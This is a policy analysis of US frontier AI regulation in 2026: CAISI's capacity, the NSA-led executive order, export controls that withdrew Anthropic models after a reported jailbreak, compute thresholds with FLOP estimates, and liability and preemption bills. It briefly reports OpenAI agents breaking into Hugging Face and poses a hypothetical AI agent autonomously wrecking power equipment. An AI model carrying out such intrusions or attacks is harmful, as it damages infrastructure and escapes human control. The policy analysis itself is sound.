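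Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had £66 million a year, about six times CAISI's budget, and more than 100 technical staff. If each expert cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, 50 of them would use up CAISI's whole $15 million and leave nothing for computers. Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, so the British institute's advantage is in expertise and equipment. Transformer cautions that the American government may not be able to copy the British institute, and lists other options, such as separating CAISI from NIST or moving it to another department.

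The number of evaluations is more encouraging. CAISI completed 40 in the twenty months after the first agreements, or about two a month. If five developers each released a major model or update every two months, a compulsory scheme would need 30 evaluations a year, or two and a half a month, which is close to CAISI's current pace. But the count is little guide to how thorough the evaluations were, because NIST does not define an evaluation. It could be anything from a week of hacking tests to a full study of several dangers. OpenAI proposed that a company be allowed to release its model if CAISI missed a deadline, and such a law would also put pressure on an underfunded institute to choose the shorter test.

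In July 2026 Republican congressman Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, FedScoop reported. He withdrew it because he thought it was too early to know how much the institute needed, though Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Obernolte said the attack underscored the urgency of CAISI's work.

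### The executive order of June 2026

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the leading role to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of what a model can do in cyberattacks. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses would fall outside the definition.

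The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with developers. A developer would ask whether a model it was building was covered. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and officials would choose these partners together, and the public would get the model some time after them.

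BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the final order with a draft from May. The draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some industry officials had wanted 14. The draft also left out the commerce secretary. The final order requires the agencies in charge to consult him through NIST, but the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, still does not lead. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, defended CAISI's evaluations that month in a letter copied to the heads of several of the agencies in charge (Budd, 2026).

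The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises requiring a licence or clearance before release. Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that the administration would have needed a statute to impose such a requirement lawfully and that courts would quickly block any attempt without one. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a statute written for another purpose.

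### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

On 12 June the department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was the publicly available version. Officials cited a cybersecurity risk. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) apparently prompted the decision, which did not follow any formal testing process or agreed threshold. The scheme in the executive order was not yet ready.

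Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, so the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Brad Smith of Microsoft instead said that officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market and, when the company refused, had used export controls to get the same result. The two accounts are consistent if Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality, which would have left it little choice but to block all users.

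The legal basis was doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a model's future answers don't exist yet, so a foreign user has only potential access to them, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access does not count as releasing technology. The department could in principle have listed the models as controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025. Just Security had expected the courts to stop this kind of measure, but a court can act only if someone sues. Anthropic instead spent the next two and a half weeks negotiating, and Fable 5 returned in early July.

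OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it first released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman announced this as "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". The administration cleared a wide release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the models the next day.

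OpenAI's case was milder than Anthropic's because the restriction came before launch, so nobody lost a service they already used. It also involved some testing, which OpenAI did with the Commerce Department, according to Axios. But the first serious case did not go through the single point of contact alone. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* relays a report that OpenAI paused its launch in consultation with two White House offices, one for science policy and one for cybersecurity.

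Three weeks after proposing an institute that could advise but not block, OpenAI accepted a delay from officials who had no published standard. Mowshowitz had expected this kind of informal veto even without a law to authorise it. A developer that has just watched a rival lose its best products is likely to accept one.

### What Smith and Hassabis concluded

Smith supported the decision to act. In *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, he told Nolan (2026) that officials had information that led them to see an urgent risk, and that frontier models need an assessment before release. He complained that the government had only one tool, which was poorly suited to the job, and that companies were living under "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He wanted the government to have a light touch but enough power to do what was necessary. He did not say who should hold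 that power or repeat Microsoft's 2023 request for licences.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in written rules, because it sells American technology worldwide and foreign customers had just seen a service withdrawn overnight. A British lawmaker complained that hospitals and researchers had lost access, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the episode a lesson in relying on too few suppliers. Smith said customers would not buy American services unless they were confident of continued supply. With written rules, a hospital would know on what grounds a model might be withdrawn and how much warning to expect, though a withdrawal would still be possible.

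Hassabis drew a similar lesson and cited the withdrawal in arguing for his standards body. According to Axios, he had already spent months building support for the plan when he published it in July, so the withdrawal supported his case but did not prompt it. He also warned that within 18 months, today's hacking abilities and graver biological and nuclear dangers could be available in open models beyond any government's control. Anthropic could switch off Fable because customers used it through Anthropic's own computers. A developer cannot switch off copies of an open model that people have downloaded, so testing one is useful mainly before release.

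### A licence without written rules

Critics from different political camps described the result as a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, concluded that the voluntary programme had in practice become compulsory approval before release. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same view in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Its author, Adam Conner, conceded that no single step had created such a system and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he thought every later "voluntary" request now came with the threat of export controls.

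Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system, and officials might have stopped there, but the administration's secrecy makes Conner's reading more plausible. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July the administration and companies were discussing standards that would set benchmarks and timelines for new models. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the method for approving models "almost vibes-based" and blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so never hired the necessary experts.

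An informal veto lacks the published criteria, deadline and right of appeal that could make a licence tolerable. The public also can't check whether officials treat rivals alike. Conner imagined an administration that secretly gave one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or held back one company's model while approving a competitor's. He had no evidence that either had happened, but outsiders would find it hard to tell under an unpublished framework.

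The secrecy also harms safety. Nobody outside the government and Anthropic can judge how serious the flaw in Fable was, or whether Anthropic had fixed it when the model returned in July. Other developers learned little about which weaknesses to look for in their own models. If CAISI had tested the reported jailbreak against a published threshold, officials could have acted almost as quickly and left a record that others could use.

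Conner proposed that Congress let the executive branch keep the power to restrict a model, but only temporarily and with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. This is close to the temporary restriction in Anthropic's June framework. It would work better with a well-funded CAISI, because a judge would want to see test results.

In October, Conner (2026) wrote in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for testing because the 2024 agreements relied on close work with the British institute, the larger of the two testing bodies. If the framework kept that institute from testing American models before release, CAISI, with a sixth of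 the British institute's funding, would have to find the models' weaknesses without its help.

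## Which companies and models each proposal would cover

Anthropic's 2026 framework would set its training-compute threshold at a tenth of the one in the three state laws, but it would exempt companies that have neither large AI revenue nor a large research budget. Google would use the states' threshold at first and later replace it with a test of what a model can do. OpenAI has not proposed a numerical threshold.

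### Three kinds of threshold

Legislators can base a threshold on the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company, or what the model can do. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on AI policy. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found problems with all three kinds of threshold.

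Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so it has time to prepare, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm the figure. But training compute is only a rough indicator of danger. Different kinds of model, such as chatbots and video generators, need very different amounts of it, and it doesn't show how many people will use the model.

A threshold based on company size is easier to check and spares firms that can't afford to comply, but size has even less to do with danger. DeepSeek was fairly small when it released R1, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

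A capability test comes closest to measuring the danger, but nobody can run it until the model exists, which is too late for rules about training. Experts also disagree about which tests to trust, and a developer that tests its own model has a reason not to test thoroughly. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide whether it applied to them, which led to widespread non-compliance.

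They recommended using training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. They also considered a model's number of users, which European Union regulators may take into account but the American companies' proposals don't use.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

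Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). That is just above Anthropic's 2026 threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of the states' threshold of 10^26.

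The formula works well for models whose details are public. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, lists the same figure.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of Anthropic's threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the extra training was probably much too small to bring the total up to the threshold. R1 would therefore probably have been exempt under Anthropic's 2026 proposal, although Anthropic cited its answers about biological weapons in 2025 as a reason for government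 testing.

### The tests side by side

| Proposal or law | Training compute | Company size | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Yes, no figure | About $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Yes, no figure |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in AI research spending | Possibly later |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | No figure | "Large" developers for audits, no figure | "Most capable" models for federal testing, no figure |
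| Google, June 2026 | 10^26 FLOP at first | None | Later, based on help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | None stated | None stated | Set benchmark scores |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million in revenue, for the heaviest duties | None |

The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's 2025 proposal were only examples. Anthropic said it had discussed them internally and asked start-ups for their views. Within a year, the revenue threshold rose fivefold, while the spending threshold stayed the same.

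The proposals also combine their tests differently. Under Anthropic's 2026 framework, a company has duties only if it passes both the compute test and one of the two size tests. Under the state laws, training compute alone triggers some basic duties, such as publishing a short report on each new model and reporting serious incidents. Companies that also have revenue above $500 million take on heavier duties, including the safety framework.

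The states count all revenue of a company and its affiliates, so a large supermarket chain would become a "large frontier developer" as soon as it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic proposes counting only revenue from AI, which would exclude the chain's grocery sales.

A federal bill that followed OpenAI's blueprint would probably use the states' thresholds to decide who must be audited, but mandatory testing by CAISI could cover a smaller group.

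### Where 10^26 came from

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP entered American policy through President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more compute than that. This number was to apply only until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. It was about five times Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which GPT-4 had already passed.

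The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the order ended. SB 1047 had combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million, and the Biden administration used it again in its export rule on model weights. New York's original RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, also covered models above 10^26 only if their computing power cost more than $100 million.

New York's amended RAISE Act drops the cost test. It also defines a large developer by California's revenue threshold instead of by spending on computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois then used the same definitions.

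Google calls the threshold of 10^26 operations a "placeholder" and says a count of operations is both too broad and too narrow as a measure of risk. It would still use the threshold until NIST or the proposed FARO writes a capability standard, which Google says should happen "promptly." The Biden order had a similar plan, and the number is still in use three years later, so Google's placeholder could also last a long time.

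### Four invented companies

These companies are imaginary, but each resembles a kind that exists.

| Company | Largest model | Revenue and AI research spending | Anthropic, 2026 | Google, at first | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $40 million; $1.2 billion | Covered | Covered | Basic duties only |
| Mid-sized open-weight developer | 1.2 × 10^25 | $200 million; $300 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
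| Large cloud company | 3 × 10^25 | $80 billion, of which $5 billion from AI; $4 billion | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Foreign laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $60 million, but its parent group earns $5 billion; $400 million | Exempt | Covered | All duties |

The start-up has one of the more powerful models in the table but almost no customers, so the states would not require it to publish a safety framework. Anthropic's spending test handles this case well, because a company can't train many models of this size without spending heavily.

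The open-weight developer has the model from the worked example. The revenue threshold Anthropic proposed in 2025 might have covered this developer, but its 2026 threshold does not. If the model proved good at designing viruses, only a capability test like the one Google wants to introduce later would bring the developer under the rules, and by then anyone could have downloaded the model.

The cloud company also rents computers to other AI developers, but that doesn't make it a frontier developer in New York. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the term there excludes companies that only host, license or build on other firms' models. Anthropic's framework doesn't specify whether rent from AI companies counts as AI revenue. This company spends enough on research to be covered either way, but the answer could matter for a smaller one.

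Anthropic's test does not cover the foreign laboratory because the framework, unlike the state laws, has no rule for adding a parent company's revenue or spending to the laboratory's own. A bill could easily fix this, but collecting a fine from a laboratory with no American office would be much harder. New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

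### How many real developers each test would cover

By mid-2025 Epoch had found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from twelve developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. Eight of these developers almost certainly meet at least one of the size thresholds in Anthropic's proposal. Inflection probably doesn't, and Aramco, Mistral and Zhipu are hard to judge from outside.

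Only two of the models had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a more speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch had no figures for some of the newest models from OpenAI and Google, so two is the minimum number of developers.

The numbers must be higher now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80. The mid-2025 list had almost three models per developer, and at that rate 30 models would come from about eleven developers. A reasonable low guess is the five developers that had published fuller safety frameworks by July 2026.

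| Test | Developers, mid-2025 | Rough estimate, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP alone | 12 | 15 or more |
| Anthropic's 2026 test | About 8 | 8 to 12 |
| 10^26 FLOP (Google at first, and the states' basic duties) | At least 2 | 5 to 11 |
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue (the states' full duties) | At least 2 | 5 to 10 |

The late-2026 estimates for the first two tests allow for the possibility that Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, which can all afford it, have each trained a model using more than 10^25 FLOP since the list was made. The range for Anthropic's proposal also allows for growth at Mistral. Nobody can count the companies that OpenAI's proposal or Google's future capability test would cover until someone defines the criteria.

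Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives a similar estimate of five to eight companies for SB 53. But it also says that no existing model comes close to 10^26, which would mean the law covers no companies. Epoch's figure for Grok-3 contradicts that claim about existing models.

All these counts are uncertain because developers rarely publish their training compute. When Epoch inferred compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so an error of that size could move the model across the states' threshold. After its law takes effect in January, New York will publish a list of the large developers that register there, which should provide better information.

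### Dangerous models below the line

California's legislature acknowledged that a high threshold could miss dangerous models. SB 53's text in AGORA's database includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

As training methods improve, dangerous models become more likely to fall below the compute thresholds. Suppose training a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds every year. After one year, an equally dangerous model would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the states' threshold. After three years it would take 4.4 × 10^24, which is also below Anthropic's.

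Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's answers, has a similar effect. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 20 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating the text takes about 5 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. The total is below 10^25, so the small model passes a threshold of 10^25 or higher only if the law also counts the computing power used to train the large one.

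The original RAISE Act counted a distilled version of a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing power. But its main duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing in total, so a small company copying a rival's model would still have been exempt. The amended act dropped the distillation clause. Anthropic treats unauthorised distillation as a security problem and wants companies to report it to the government and one another, but it doesn't mention distilled models in its compute threshold.

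Computing power used after training is harder still to include. A model can often solve harder problems if it works for longer before answering, or if many copies work together. A company could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then let it use a thousand times as much computing power on each question, which would improve its abilities without changing its training compute. The state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but not ordinary use. This omission is becoming more important. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity as a whole. A capability test can account for extra thinking time if the testers allow the model as much of it as a determined user would.

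The state laws also leave out specialised models. They cover only general-purpose models trained on broad data, so a model that only designs proteins or viruses is exempt however much computing power it used. Epoch found no biology model above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, so Anthropic's threshold would not have covered any of them either. Biden's order set a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but neither the states nor the companies kept it.

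Supporters of high thresholds can reply that the largest models usually reach a dangerous ability first. If the law makes their developers test for it, the government gets a warning before smaller companies catch up. This is a good reason to start with the largest models, but a warning helps only if the government uses the time to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### The burden on newcomers

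Lower thresholds would cover more models, and the number covered is expected to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even for models above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch's median projection is 235 by 2030. CAISI has been completing about two evaluations a month, so it could not examine that many models closely without far more staff.

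The size tests in Anthropic's proposal would limit how many companies it covers. Cesar Fernandez, who manages Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED countered that a handful of promising startups arguably could, since developing a competitive model now takes billions of dollars.

Both have a point, because spending at the frontier has grown so much. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion every nine days. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. Anthropic would therefore probably have been exempt under its own 2026 test while it was developing Claude 3 Opus, which was one of the best models in the world when it came out in March 2024 and which Epoch estimates at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.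 The same exemption would help the next such company but leave its models unexamined.

Small companies don't need a total exemption. Annual audits and regular risk reports could seriously burden a firm of a hundred people, but a basic test of whether a model can help someone build weapons would cost little compared with training the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Congress could require the test for every model above 10^25 FLOP and reserve the heavier duties for large companies and for any model that does worryingly well on it. This would use training compute as a first filter, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended.

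Someone would also have to keep the thresholds up to date. Anthropic wants a government agency to review its criteria at least once a year. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, though only the legislature can make them. One option is a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as a tenth of the largest training run so far. Epoch's median projection is that only about 11 new notable models would exceed that level in 2030, which an institute could manage. But a moving threshold would eventually exempt models as powerful as those it once covered, even if they could still help someone make a virus.

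European Union regulators can also designate individual models below the default 10^25 threshold, using evidence such as a model's test results or number of users. A panel of scientists can alert them to models below the threshold that may need designation. None of the American company proposals includes a comparable power to cover an individual dangerous model.

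## Liability limits, safe harbors and the displacement of state law

In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for protection from liability, and asked California to accept other authorities' safety agreements in place of its own rules. By June 2026 OpenAI opposed blanket safe harbors but still wanted federal law to displace state rules on frontier safety. That same month, Anthropic proposed that obeying federal rules should give a company no protection from lawsuits.

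These requests involve four kinds of legal protection that are easy to confuse.

| Protection | What it does | What an injured person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Stops courts from holding the developer liable for certain harms | Sue someone else, such as the criminal who used the model |
| Defence earned by compliance | Helps a developer defeat a claim by showing that it met a standard | Sue, with less chance of winning |
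| Compliance by agreement | Treats a developer as obeying one law because it accepted another authority's rules | Sue as before |
| Preemption | Displaces state law with federal law | Depends on whether Congress displaces only safety rules or injury claims too |

People use "safe harbor" for both immunity and a defence earned by compliance, so the term alone doesn't show how much a bill would protect a company.

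### OpenAI's two requests of 2025

In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI proposed a voluntary scheme in which the government would "provide participating companies with liability protections including preemption" of state rules on frontier model security. The word "including" suggests that OpenAI wanted other protections too, but it did not specify them. It wanted to free companies from the uncertainty that "some state-based liability regimes" created, so it may have had lawsuits in mind as well as regulations. The text does not make clear whether accident victims would keep their right to sue.

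OpenAI made a more precise request five months later, while California was considering SB 53. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom dated 11 August, asked the state to treat some developers as already complying with its frontier safety rules. A developer would qualify in either of two ways:

- It could sign a parallel framework such as the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.
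- It could enter into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant US federal agency, such as CAISI.

OpenAI was in a good position to qualify by both routes. It had announced plans to sign the EU code the week before, and it had already committed to working with CAISI on evaluations.

Lehane argued that California was considering many of the same requirements as the EU code, so companies would have to do the same work twice. He said federal testers have national security expertise and access to sensitive information that states lack. He warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which critics blame for slowing construction, and repeated OpenAI's argument about Chinese competition.

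The point about duplication is reasonable, but the two routes were far from equal. The EU code contains detailed safety commitments. CAISI's agreements let officials test models, but the institute's announcements mention no duty to fix what the testers find. A developer could therefore have replaced SB 53's duty to publish and follow a safety framework with a private testing arrangement. Under the letter's proposal, signing the agreement would have been enough, with no provision for California to check whether the company kept to it.

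California could have avoided this by comparing the rules one duty at a time, as SB 53 already does for incident reporting. OpenAI's proposal would have replaced all the duties at once, but it would not have prevented lawsuits, since a company that complies with a safety law can still be negligent.

### Immunity for the largest disasters: Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444, the Illinois bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have let developers comply by agreement. It would also have shielded a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for "critical harms", unless the developer had caused them intentionally or recklessly.

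The Illinois General Assembly's text defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either by helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

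Under this definition, a developer could have been immune if its model helped to injure 100 people, but would have faced ordinary lawsuits if it helped to injure 99. This was unusual because most limits on liability leave the company responsible for part of a very large loss.

The conditions were also easy to meet. The bill set no safety standard for the protocol and required the developer to follow it only "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that stopped monitoring its model afterwards might have kept its immunity. A developer didn't need a new protocol or report for a model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify through a European or federal agreement if it had produced a broadly similar protocol.

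Recklessness, which means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, is much harder to prove than negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the law professor Anat Lior explained that the law typically applies strict liability to highly dangerous activities, so even a careful company must pay for the harm it causes, whatever its state of mind. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little.

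OpenAI supported the bill and argued that it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, and the company's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

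OpenAI backed away from the bill's safe harbor in May, when Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had supported the bill for its contribution to common safety standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on liability for an endorsement (Transformer, cited in Miller 2026, *It's just a bill*).

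Some evidence supports this explanation. The bill's provision on European and federal agreements closely matched what OpenAI had asked Newsom for in August 2025, so the company had a reason other than immunity to support the bill. But immunity was the bill's main effect. A developer that published nothing would have lost the immunity but paid no fine, so developers would have had little reason to comply without it. OpenAI is unlikely to have overlooked that provision, especially after asking the federal government for liability protections the year before.

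The Illinois General Assembly's official history of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), records no vote on it. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline several times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. The legislature instead passed SB 315, a successor to SB 3261 that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

Individuals can't sue under SB 315, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*. Someone injured by a model can't sue over a missing audit alone but can still bring any claim existing law allows, such as negligence, so developers aren't immune from lawsuits.

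### Certification as a defence: California's SB 813

SB 813, the California bill on independent assessment that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026, began in 2025 as a proposal to offer legal protection in exchange for voluntary certification. The state attorney general would approve private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications.

The March 2025 version of SB 813 made certification an affirmative defence, so a defendant who proved certification would defeat the claim. The defence covered personal injury and property damage of any size, which made it broader than the Illinois bill, and the only exception was for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), concluded that this amounted to "near total immunity".

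They gave the example of a company that buys a certified system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the system's developer, because neither had intended the death. The private body that certified the system might lose its approval, but this would not compensate anyone.

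Fathom, which sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, supported it along with 21 individuals. A group of academics and other experts argued that independent bodies could update safety standards faster than government agencies can. Opponents included consumer groups, trial lawyers, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group. No frontier developer appears by name on either side. In the analysis, the trade groups object to unclear standards and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies, not to the legal protection.

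The trial lawyers argued that a special defence was unnecessary because courts already let a company present its compliance with good safety standards as evidence that it was careful. If the standards turn out to be poor, the court can consider that too. SB 813 would have made the certificate decisive, so courts could not have considered whether the standards were poor.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would start by assuming that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but an injured person could overcome this with evidence. The presumption would have changed little unless a judge or jury gave the certificate extra weight, because the injured person in a negligence case already has to prove that the developer was careless.

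Even this version stalled when a committee held the bill on 23 May 2025, according to BillTrack50. McNerney later rebuilt it around state standards for assessing AI. The summary in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows that the liability shield for developers was gone by June 2026. That version also said that breaking one of the new standards would not by itself make a company liable. OpenAI's endorsement therefore came after the shield had been removed.

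### The federal RISE Act

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, offered AI developers a narrower immunity, covering mistakes that happen when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in work for clients. A developer would be immune from many civil claims if it published a model card and its design specifications and kept them up to date. It would lose this immunity if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

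The bill relied on having a professional between the model and the client. A doctor, for example, can check a model's suggested dose and is already responsible for the patient's treatment. Giving the developer immunity makes more sense in this case than when a model acts alone, but a doctor may be unable to notice a subtle error. The bill would not protect a developer from claims by the victims of a cyberattack, because they are not clients of a professional who used the model. It appears to have gone no further than its introduction.

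### What the companies wanted in 2026

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 called for liability rules that "preserve accountability for severe harms" and rejected blanket safe harbors. That wording leaves room for a limited safe harbor, such as a presumption for certified models or the RISE Act's protection, but the position was still a considerable change from OpenAI's in March 2025. One likely reason is that OpenAI now wanted governments to make testing compulsory, so they would not need to offer legal protection as an incentive to take part.

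OpenAI continued to ask for federal preemption, and its request now covered state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" as a completed federal framework. Lehane wrote in September that states should keep raising their standards until that framework is complete.

The clause does not make clear whether negligence law counts as regulation. The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), where it held that a federal law displacing state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked many injury claims over devices that the government had approved. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue a drug maker even though the government had approved the drug's label. The same agency regulates both drugs and devices, but Congress had written an express preemption clause only for devices. OpenAI's support for accountability suggests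 that it would let injury claims continue, but a bill would need to preserve them explicitly.

Anthropic's framework states that federal law should not displace claims under state statutes or common law, the rules developed by judges, which include most negligence law. It also states that following the federal rules should not give a company "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". This would rule out the protections in SB 3444 and in both early versions of SB 813.

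Anthropic would accept preemption only if Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, federal law would displace state rules only for specific tasks that Congress had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks or licensing evaluators. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour. The required strength of the federal law is slightly ambiguous, because Anthropic presents the power to block models as a set of options. Presumably a law without such a power would not be strong enough. The draft bill that leaked in October was harder to reconcile with this position, since it would have stopped state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

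In 2025 Google asked for federal law to displace state rules on "frontier AI development", in wording quoted by TechTarget. That is narrower than displacing all state AI law, and would probably leave states free to regulate how an employer uses a hiring tool. But Google did not make its request conditional on equally strong federal rules, so strong state rules could be replaced by weaker federal ones or by none.

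### A cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage

Suppose criminals use a model to break into the control systems of several power companies and wreck $2 billion worth of equipment. The developer had published a safety protocol and followed it, and a private body had certified the model. But the developer's engineers had known for a month about a way around the safeguards and had put off fixing it to finish another product. Assume a court would consider this careless but not reckless. The criminals are abroad and can't pay, so the power companies sue the developer.

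Under SB 3444, the developer would get more protection from liability for the attack when people had less control over its model. If the criminals chose the targets and directed the model at each step, a court would probably find meaningful human intervention. The damage would then not count as a critical harm, so the developer would have no immunity and ordinary law would apply. If an AI agent instead planned and carried out the attack by itself after one vague instruction, the developer would not be liable.

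California has gone in the opposite direction. AB 316 bars defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

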